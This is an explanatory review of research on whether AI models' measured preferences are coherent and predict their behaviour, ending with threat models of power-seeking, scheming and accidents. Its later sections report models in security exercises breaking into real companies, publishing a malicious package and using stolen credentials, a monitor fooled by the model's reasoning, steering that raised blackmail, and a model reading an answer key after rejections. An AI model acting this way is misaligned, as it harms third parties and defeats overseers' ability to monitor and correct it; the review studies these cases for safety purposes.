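Averaging a model's answers lowers its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's squared bias on a question is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3. Its error-incoherence is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so most of its error comes from answers that change between attempts. Averaging ten independent answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and leaves the bias unchanged. Error-incoherence falls to 0.03 / 0.13, or about 0.23, and most of the remaining error looks like a consistent mistake.

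Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of the science questions in GPQA, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and compared the groups with one another. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, bias didn't change, and error-incoherence dropped, as the formula predicts.

The averaged answers are more consistent, but they belong to a different system. If a company built a product that asked o4-mini 32 times and averaged the results, the lower figure would describe that product correctly. It wouldn't describe o4-mini answering once, which is how most people use a model. Similarly, a utility function fitted to pooled answers describes many copies of a model voting on every question. Unless someone builds such a system, the model acts on single answers.

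The result also depends on what we average over. In the example, suppose that 0.2 of the variance comes from differences between wordings and only 0.1 from random sampling. Averaging ten answers, each to a different wording, reduces the total to 0.03, as before. Averaging ten answers to the same wording reduces only the random part, to 0.01. The part that comes from the wording is the same in every answer, so it looks like bias. On average over the wordings a researcher might have picked, the apparent squared bias is 0.3 and error-incoherence is 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3%. The model would look almost perfectly consistent, though another wording could easily change its answer. For the same reason, repetition didn't remove the gap between Ford and colleagues' two kinds of question.

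### Are people any better?

People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome, only 22% of another group did. The average is 47%, but most psychologists conclude that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses, not that they are roughly indifferent between safe and risky programmes. An average of 55% is just as poor a summary of Sonnet 4.6, which went from 94% to 17% because of a much more trivial difference than the one between saving lives and losing them.

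The order of options affects people too, but apparently less. According to *GYROval*, survey researchers have found that people tend to favour the first options when they read a question and the last when they hear it, but others argue that the effect on written questionnaires is too small to matter in practice.

People and models differ little on some measures. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between less money now and more money later, and checked how many answers fitted a single discount rate. The published figure for ordinary adults is 96%, and Claude and Gemini both scored 93%, a difference of about one question. But when the researchers varied the amounts to find the point at which two small Qwen3 models would switch to the later payment, the results made much less sense. One of the models chose \$31 today over \$620 in a week, citing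 inflation among its reasons. The researchers didn't run the same search on people, who might also have made some odd choices, though probably not this one.

Ford and colleagues point out that people sometimes report cyclic preferences, mostly among options they value about equally, but that serious violations of transitivity are rare once researchers allow for noise in the answers. So the usual picture of people as fairly coherent depends on a statistical model that treats some contradictions as noise, much as a Thurstonian model does for AI. Ford and colleagues suggest putting their questions to people as well as models, which would help establish whether a model is less consistent than the people whose judgements it is supposed to replace.

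## Do measured preferences predict other behaviour?

Someone who says she prefers pandas to cockroaches will usually act on it, for example by giving money to a panda charity. We call it a preference largely because her words and actions are linked, and researchers can look for the same link in AI models. If a ranking captures a model's preferences, it should predict what the model does in situations that weren't used to fit the ranking.

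Held-out accuracy only weakly tests whether measured preferences predict other behaviour, because the held-out choices come from the same questionnaire. They can't distinguish a model that only grades outcomes from one that also acts on its grades. The two would differ in how hard they work, what they advise and what they refuse to do. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that definitions of goal-directedness commonly include adapting to new circumstances, which answering a questionnaire doesn't require.

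### Working for a preferred reward

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested how hard models work. They first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted separate rankings for four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%.

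They then used the outcomes as rewards. Each model wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and English translations of Chinese passages. They described a competition in the prompt and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. According to the prompt, good work could therefore bring about the outcome, which a questionnaire answer can't do. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other AI models judged which text was better without seeing the rewards. They read each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

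There were 8,400 pairs, or 75 for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome. The judges picked a winner in 3,865 of them. The table shows the main result and four other comparisons, all excluding ties.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward against less preferred reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred reward against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
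| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred rewards made no detectable difference overall, and no model did reliably better for them on any of the four tasks. A preferred reward probably had at most an eighth of the effect of an instruction to try hard. In a Thurstonian model, the effort instruction corresponds to a quality gap of 0.73 (the input to Φ), while the upper end of the interval for preferred rewards, 53.6%, corresponds to a gap of 0.09.

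The texts themselves show the same contrast. The effort instruction made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while a preferred reward made them about 2 words longer. Grant abstracts came closest to an exception. Those written for preferred rewards were about 5 words longer and won 53.8% of the time, but Zhou and Ackerman found no statistically significant difference in any feature of the texts after correcting for the number of features they checked.

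### Were the models already doing their best?

If the models were already writing as well as they could, a reward could not improve their writing. Zhou and Ackerman reply that the effort instruction improved on the children's hospital prompt, while preferred rewards did not. This shows that quality could rise, but not quite that the models had been holding back. Someone who asks for the finest abstract possible wants a somewhat different text from someone who just asks for an abstract. A model could be doing its best to meet the request in both cases, and the judges might prefer the longer, more elaborate result.

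Writing quality may also be a poor test of whether a model's preferences affect its behaviour. A surgeon who would rather save a child than a convicted murderer may still operate on both with equal care. Developers train models to do good work for every user, so a reward could have little effect on how well they write.

The rankings strengthen this objection. DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of religious groups has saving 1,000 Christians at the top and saving a single Hindu at the bottom. Nobody suspects that a preference for saving 1,000 people over one is an accident of how researchers average over prompts. Yet the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. The experiment therefore can't separate firm preferences from ones that averaging has created, since neither kind affects the quality of an essay. It does show that a high place in the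 ranking doesn't work as an incentive, which is what someone worried about GPT-4o's exchange rates would most like to know.

Harmful causes appeared in the same sort of competition and did change the work, which counts against the possible explanation that the models disbelieved or ignored what the prompt said about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. After they removed outright refusals, essays for these causes were about 15 words shorter than essays for no cause, and grant abstracts were about 20 words shorter.

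So some values, or something like them, affect how well a model works, but it is unclear whether the fitted utilities measure them. The drop in quality might come from training that makes models reluctant to help with dangerous requests, but not quite reluctant enough to refuse. If it came from utilities, quality should fall steadily as the utility of the reward falls. Across all the pairs, larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to more wins for the preferred reward. But in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, the preferred reward won 57.3% of the time, the highest figure for any tenth. Zhou and Ackerman trace this to political policies, where the models seemed to do worse work for proposals they ranked very low, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, which five of the seven ranked last. Models may therefore do worse work for outcomes they dislike without doing better work for those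 they like.

Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays did not change the result. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable models because of cost. This is a real gap, since *Utility Engineering* found more coherent preferences in more capable models.

### Advice and refusals

Measured preferences predict other behaviour much better when that behaviour is also a choice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rank correlation between a model's preferences and its advice was 0.94 to 0.98. When a user wanted to split \$100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. In a revised version, the models advised simulated users whose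 priorities matched or conflicted with the models' preferences, and all five still gave advice in line with their own preferences.

This matters because people who ask a chatbot where to donate may follow its advice. But it is weaker evidence of goals than the correlations suggest. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and the second prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. A model that recommends a charity it prefers also isn't necessarily trying to get that charity more donations.

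Refusals are more interesting evidence, because the preference questions didn't ask about refusing. The models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when a request involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of them also gave different reasons depending on the recipients. They said that donating was a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals for the most preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 51% to 61% for the least preferred quarter. In many of the other refusals for the least preferred quarter, they appealed to neutrality.

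A preference could cause both the low ranking and the refusals, but so could the recipient's reputation. A model might rank a controversial recipient low and be less likely to discuss it, without preferring that the recipient get less money. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations they found don't establish causes.

They also ran a test much like Zhou and Ackerman's. The models answered reading-comprehension questions in a competition where correct answers would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate when working for recipients they preferred. One of them scored 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no clear pattern. On harder tasks, in which the models searched the web, wrote code and solved hacking challenges, preferences made no significant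 difference. The researchers tried only ten recipients per model on these tasks, however, and could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of their preferences, or the preferences may be learned associations that are strong enough to produce a ranking but too weak to affect much else. The difference matters for safety because a suppressed preference could return in situations that the helpfulness training didn't cover. Their experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, partly because they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and so tested quick reactions more than deliberate plans.

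### Answers in the model's own words

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions without lettered options, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire, and compared the replies with utilities fitted to the possible answers. They report that the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and that this share grew with capability.

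This result is stronger than it may sound, because even a model that follows a Thurstonian ranking exactly will name its top painting only about half the time if the top two have almost the same utility. It is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on the "A or B" format. But a model might name the most famous painting in both tests out of familiarity, and its answer doesn't affect what happens to any painting. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, but this experiment can't establish that.

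### Principles and decisions

The general principles a model endorses are a poor guide to its choices in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025, *Alignment Revisited*) asked models 23 general questions and then gave them scenarios that applied the same principles. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a self-driving car swerve into one person, but not two, to save five pedestrians. How often GPT-4.1 endorsed a principle in its general answers differed from how often it followed that principle in the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points. The difference was 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions.

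Some of these differences aren't inconsistencies. Someone can accept sacrificing one person for five without accepting the sacrifice of two. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. A model that answers yes, and then picks the richer man when it plays a woman called Kate, has not contradicted itself, because the question is about people in general. But Gu and colleagues show that small details can matter a lot, since the same model picked the better-looking partner when it played Peter, a man with the same looks and income as Kate.

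Another approach is to infer a model's preferences from its decisions and then test whether those preferences predict anything new. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with medical cases, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, separately, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then calculated which relative penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained the model's decisions.

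Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and a deferral costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are:

- 1 − p for diagnosing the illness
- 4p for ruling it out
- 0.5 for deferring

The choice with the lowest expected loss is to rule the illness out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. An observer can infer the relative losses from the values of p at which a model switches decisions. Real decisions are noisier, so Yamin and colleagues used a statistical model in which options with lower expected loss are more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be.

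The costs the researchers recovered matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models said they would use matched only 24% to 60%. The comparison favours the recovered costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred so often that a very low cost of deferral would explain most of their decisions. Still, the models' own reports were clearly a bad guide to their decisions.

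Predicting the effect of a new prompt is a harder test. When the prompt told a model which costs to use, the recovered costs predicted fairly well how much its decisions would improve, with a correlation of 0.56. When the prompt instead gave the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26. Learning the probability should change what a decision-maker believes about the patient, but not how bad it thinks a missed illness would be. The models instead behaved as if the cost of deferring had risen, and preferences that shift when a model is given a relevant fact are not much use for predicting how it will respond to facts.

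Measured preferences and behaviour also differ in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the final round of several games, where players have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and about effects on the environment varied by game and model.

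### Reading preferences from activations

If behaviour gives such mixed results, looking inside the model might help. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can check whether these contain anything like the fitted utilities by using a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

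Researchers find the weights that work best for some outcomes, then test the formula on others. Such a simple formula can do very little computation, so if it works on new outcomes, the activations must already contain the information in an easily readable form.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes of this kind on the activations for single outcomes. The probes became more accurate as models got larger, and in the largest models they predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. Since each probe uses the activations for one outcome at a time, the information that predicts the model's choices is present before the model has another outcome to compare.

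However, that information need not be a valuation, because activations also reflect a text's topic, its tone and whether it describes a disaster. Anyone who read the 500 outcomes could use such clues to guess that a model will prefer a medical cure to a kayak, without knowing how the model chooses.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether their probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations detected preferences or only what the tasks were about. The probe predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87, or 0.83 for topics it had not seen in training. A second probe, trained on a text encoder (a separate network that summarises what a text is about), did worse. When Gemma acted as the default assistant, both probes rated harmless tasks above harmful ones. When it played an evil character, the probe on Gemma's activations reversed that order, but the encoder probe did not, even though the encoder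 read the same conversation. Gemma's activations therefore seem to track what the current character favours, and not only what the tasks are about.

Even a signal that tracks preferences this well may have little influence on behaviour. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents lengths of time in order, from seconds to centuries, and that a probe could distinguish short-term from long-term preferences in its activations with 99.2% accuracy. Yet when a deadline ruled out one of the investments on offer, the same model chose by position in the list instead of using its information about time.

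### Changing the signal

Researchers can test whether a signal affects choices by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations while it reads part of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues added this vector while Gemma read one task and subtracted it while Gemma read the other. The chance that the default assistant picked a task rose from about 1% with the strongest steering against it to about 99% with the strongest steering towards it. The largest vector they used was only 6% of the activations' average size, and a vector of the same size in a random direction had no effect. Gemma then carried out the task it had picked, so steering changed what it did as well as what it said it preferred.

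Steering in the same direction could also make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and made it less likely to raise ethical concerns about material in a long prompt. This is the best evidence so far that a single internal signal connects measured preferences with other behaviour. But the signal might instead mean roughly "go ahead with this". Such a signal would affect task choice, refusals and ethical warnings in much the same way, and a model could have it without ranking states of the world.

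In both Gemma and the small Qwen model, the best layers for steering came before the best layer for reading. Gilg and colleagues' probe was most accurate at layer 32, but steering had the most effect at layer 23. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that layer 26 was best for reading and layers 19 to 22 were best for steering. Perhaps the model has largely made its choice by the layer where the signal is easiest to read, so the signal there reflects the decision rather than causing it. Steering was much weaker in the Qwen model. It multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by at most 3.4, and stronger steering made the text worse.

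*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It studied patterns in the model's activations that correspond to emotions. Anthropic reports that these patterns strongly predicted the model's choices among 64 activities, which ranged from being "trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people. Adding the pattern for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made the model more likely to prefer that option. This result is less circular than steering with a probe trained on choices, because the patterns also respond to descriptions of characters who feel those emotions, where the model has nothing to choose.

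Successful steering doesn't show that a preference is stable, however, because an internal signal can completely control a choice and still depend on the wording of the prompt. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, and estimated that they dislike inequality more than people do in similar experiments. Both steering and rewording the game to hide its social context could shift these choices.

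Steering could also help explain Zhou and Ackerman's result. Researchers could raise the internal signal while a model reads about the reward for winning an essay competition, then check whether the essay improves. An improvement would suggest that models can work harder for outcomes they value, and that the rewards in the original experiment didn't move the signal enough. If the signal changed which reward a model picked but not how well it wrote, the fitted utilities would describe how models choose between options, but very little of what they try to achieve.

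## Which threat models need a single coherent goal?

The best-known argument that advanced AI is dangerous assumes an agent with one consistent set of preferences guiding everything it does. A model that ranked outcomes consistently but never acted on that ranking would not fit this assumption. Other accounts of how AI could do serious harm assume much less coherence, and one describes something that has already happened.

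### The classic argument

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Very capable agents will avoid such choices.
3. Very capable agents will therefore act as expected utility maximisers.
4. For almost any utility function, an agent can get more utility with more resources, and less once someone has switched it off.
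5. Very capable agents will therefore seek power and resist shutdown, whatever their goals are.

Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function means that maximising utility need not involve seeking power. A robot whose utility function rewards only its exact twitches, for example, has no use for money. Elliott Thornley disputes the argument's initial premise, that agents who don't maximise expected utility hurt themselves. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley reviews the theorems cited for this premise and finds that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes which preferences fit an expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't show that agents with other preferences can be exploited. "Dutch book" arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit, but only from people whose probabilities are inconsistent. The complete class theorem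 covers self-defeating policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

That leaves money pumps, which are sequences of trades in which an agent loses something and gains nothing. The stamp dealer's trick works on intransitive preferences. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a different one for incomplete preferences. Suppose Ann owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and a dealer has her lost wedding album. She can't rank the egg against the album, and she still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. But she prefers the egg and the dollar to the egg alone.

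1. The dealer offers her the album for the egg and the dollar. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept.
2. The dealer then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. She doesn't prefer the album either, so she may accept again.

Ann has her egg back and has lost a dollar, even though she knew from the start which trades were coming.

Thornley replies that her preferences allow her to accept both trades but don't require her to. She could follow the rule that once she has turned something down, she never takes anything she likes less. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This rule protects her from every money pump of this kind. It also never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can plan ahead. Suppose she has turned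 down A, so the rule forbids B, which she likes less than A, and leaves her with only C, which she likes less than B. By transitivity, she also likes C less than A. Both remaining options are therefore worse than A, and if she had planned ahead, she wouldn't have given up A to reach them.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, replied that Ann has no reason to refuse the second trade when it comes. She can no longer get the egg and the dollar, and the egg alone is no worse than the album. On his view, a rational choice depends only on what is still available.

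That may be right about rationality, but the classic argument needs a prediction about what capable AI systems will do. An AI that followed Thornley's rule would lose nothing by it, so nothing obvious would force it to complete its preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so those arguments depend on this point too. Gaps could even be useful, because an agent with a gap between shutdown today and shutdown next week would have no reason to use resources to delay shutdown, even if the delay earned it a little more.

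The rule works only if the system remembers its earlier choices. A chatbot that made the first trade in one conversation and the second in another, with no record connecting them, could lose the dollar. A model might be easy to exploit across many conversations even if it can't be exploited within any one of them.

The rule also makes an agent's preferences hard to infer from its behaviour. An observer who saw Ann keep the album might conclude that she prefers it to the egg. But if she had started with the album and the dollar, she would have ended up with the egg. No strict ranking of the egg and the album fits both cases, unless we count "the album, having given up the egg and a dollar" as a separate outcome. Redescribing outcomes in this way is also what made Maurice the traveller consistent.

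One way to give coherence more content is to limit what can count as an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) proves a result for a simple deterministic world by considering only values over the world's state at one final time. An agent can contradict itself under this restriction. Suppose it could reach either X or Y from two different starting points, and it heads for X from one and for Y from the other. No strict preference between X and Y fits both choices. The restriction also rules out the twitching robot's utility function, which scores the twitches along the way. But it assumes that the agent cares about how the world ends up, and a sceptic about the classic argument would want evidence for that assumption.

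### A pressure towards coherence

Grace defends the weaker claim that incoherent agents face pressure to become more coherent. In one example, an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades it to \$7 to add morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for something no better than the \$5 membership. Some utility function fits all three choices, but if the bot favours a better membership and a lower price and just weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. That gives both the bot and its developers a reason to change it, and a rival bot that doesn't waste money has an advantage.

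Grace expects systems under this pressure to become more consistent versions of themselves. A system that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than come to value the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. A more consistent system also gets more done, much as a company does when new chief executives stop reversing all their predecessors' decisions.

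Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure is probably strongest where the same trade-off comes up constantly and mistakes cost money, as in buying advertising. Working out a complete ranking of preferences takes effort, and a gap in the ranking does no harm if nobody exploits it.

In the comments on Grace's post, Richard Ngo objected that we don't know what it means for a real system to be an expected utility maximiser on the inside. He compared utility to the health points of characters in video games. We could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but doctors can't find them in a patient. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed, but would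 not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points. Both seem right, at different levels of description. A utility function might predict which trades an AI system accepts and still be useless for predicting how further training would change it.

In 2021, Shah accepted that the pressure could turn weak goals into strong ones but doubted that intelligence gives a system even weak goals, citing GPT-3 as one example. Developers now train models to carry out tasks on their own, which gives them goals in at least the weak sense. It remains unclear whether the pressure only makes a model pursue each task more coherently or also unites everything it does under a single goal.

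### Sorting the threats

| Threat | Coherence it needs | Level that matters | Findings that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global maximiser | One lasting goal in every context | All of a model's characters and copies together | Goals that change with the context, with nothing in common underneath |
| Messy goal-directedness | Several drives that often favour the same means | One agent across many situations | Drives that disappear in new situations, or conflict over whether to gain power |
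| Reckless pursuit of a task | One goal for the length of one attempt | A single attempt | Models that reliably stop when a task would do harm |
| Accidents | None | A single action and what led up to it | Rare errors, or models that catch them in time |

Some evidence already counts against a global maximiser in today's models, such as the rankings and exchange rates that shifted between a school essay and a video script. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests more directly whether a single ranking plus random noise could produce models' choices. If every option had the same kind of noise, a model that picked x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time would have to pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Models violated this rule to a statistically significant degree in every combination of model and dataset. This rules out a single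 ranking with the same noise on every option. It doesn't rule out the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, because unequal noise can also break the rule.

Such findings are weaker evidence against a model having a hidden goal. That model would have no reason to reveal its goal in a questionnaire about kayaks, and could give whatever answers its training had rewarded. A better test would create situations where the model could hide its goal only by giving up progress toward it, or look inside the model for preferences that all of its characters share, as Gilg and colleagues began to do.

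### Messy goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if a system's thinking separates into a goal and a general ability to pursue goals. Changing the goal would then direct the same ability at something else. Goal-directedness is "messy" if it comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that respond to particular situations. People are somewhere in the middle. We can plan a job we've never done before, but we also eat cookies just because we see them. Carlsmith expects AI systems at around human level to stay messy to some extent, because rules of thumb are fast and can work better than explicit reasoning in familiar situations.

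Agents without a single coherent goal can still seek power, as many people do. An AI agent might have a drive to finish its tasks and another to please its users, with no fixed trade-off between them. More computing power and less supervision could help with both, which would give the agent a reason to seek them. Cyclic preferences and unstable trade-offs are serious problems for the idea of a global maximiser, but they would make little difference to this reason for seeking power.

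Scheming probably requires a more coherent goal. A schemer behaves well in training because it has calculated that this will bring it power later, so its good behaviour can't be pure habit. It has to be ready to stop behaving well once that no longer helps it gain power. A model whose helpfulness comes from a collection of learned tastes and reflexes would need a lot of reorganisation to become a schemer.

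Messiness might also make schemers less competent. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would get in the way however hard he tried. If values and abilities are mixed in this way in AI models, the quality of a schemer's work might reveal that it is scheming. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models wrote slightly shorter essays for harmful causes, which looks a bit like Bob's problem, though many people do well in jobs they do only for the money.

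### One task, pursued too far

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a set starting point to success, failure or a time limit. An AI model could do great harm within one episode without any goal that lasts beyond it.

Anthropic describes the best-documented case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Four Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises, in seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. The models had to retrieve secret text, the "flag", from a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

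Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, where it published a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

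Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its private reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first report, in July, largely took these statements at face value. Its researchers then re-ran the model from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to think the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

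The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

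Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they did. The models could still have had a hidden goal, since they don't write down everything that influences them. But the assigned goal of getting the flag is enough to explain the transcripts, including the phone number, the email address and the package. We would expect a lasting drive for power to also produce actions unrelated to the exercise, and Anthropic reports that the models never strayed from trying to solve it.

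Even so, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the attack. The monitor, itself an AI model, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning behind them, but only about 1% when it could. The talk of a simulation in that reasoning had made the attack look harmless. So a model can get past oversight without trying to.

This kind of harm depends on how persistently a model pursues a task during one attempt and what makes it stop, not on whether it ranks countries or charities consistently. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The absolute rates may not mean much, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and in every harmful run the model correctly believed that at least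 some of the situation was fake. But the drop suggests that developers can reduce this kind of harm without first determining what a model ultimately values.

Training might teach models to ignore boundaries as well as stop them from doing so. Anthropic suspects that models learn this behavior from flawed training tasks that reward cheating. Researchers trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and it attacked a simulated copy of the AI website Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models did so.

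### Accidents

Models can also do harm without pursuing anything for long, as in Hägele and colleagues' example of the AI that neglects a nuclear power plant for French poetry. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, describe a related problem, in which a model with acceptable goals behaves badly because of how its work has been going. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, without changing anything inside the model, it expressed more frustration and broke more rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points.

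In experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues, steering a model's activations towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that the steering changed neither the model's goals nor its understanding of the situation. It is hard to be sure, because the steering might well have changed how the model weighed its goals. Either way, tests that start from a fresh conversation show how a model behaves when nothing has gone wrong yet, so Jhaveri and colleagues want some tests to begin with a history of failure or success.

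### When the average is the danger

A pooled average can hide all four of these threats, but sometimes the average itself is what we should worry about. Suppose a model recommends one of two charities to each user and picks charity A 50.5% of the time. If we count each recommendation of A as +1 and each recommendation of B as −1, the mean per recommendation (the bias) is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. If the recommendations are independent, A's expected lead after n of them (the drift) is 0.01 × n, while the typical random variation (the noise) is √n.

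| Recommendations | Drift | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The drift caused by the model's lean equals the noise after 10,000 recommendations and is ten times the noise after a million. If the right result is an even split, variance makes up 99.99% of the model's error in a single recommendation but only about 1% of its error in the total after a million. No user could notice the lean, and a researcher would need about 40,000 recommendations before it reached two standard deviations.

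The calculation relies heavily on independence, meaning that knowing the random part of one recommendation doesn't help predict the random part of another. A news story or a change to the model's instructions could push thousands of recommendations in the same direction. If the correlation between each pair of recommendations is even 0.0001, the variance of the total is n + 0.0001 × n(n − 1), which is always more than the square of the drift. The drift then never exceeds the noise, however many recommendations the model makes. Independence is an even worse assumption for one agent on a long task, because each action starts from the results of the last. Errors may then compound, or the agent may notice and correct them.

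A drift like this doesn't require a goal. The model might favour A only because A's name is more familiar, and A would still receive the extra money. "It slightly favours A" is the right description for someone deciding whether to let a model advise a million people, though it barely helps predict any one conversation. Weak leanings in a questionnaire could therefore matter a great deal if they carry over to advice, as preferences between donation recipients did in Slama and colleagues' experiments.

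### Will training for long tasks produce coherence?

Developers are training models to work on longer and longer tasks, and some people think this makes coherent optimisers almost inevitable. RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods, which is more or less what a coherent optimiser is. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that smarter models will get better at achieving what their training rewards. The disagreement is about what happens when models fail to achieve it, and Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends in smaller models more than thought experiments about superintelligent ones.

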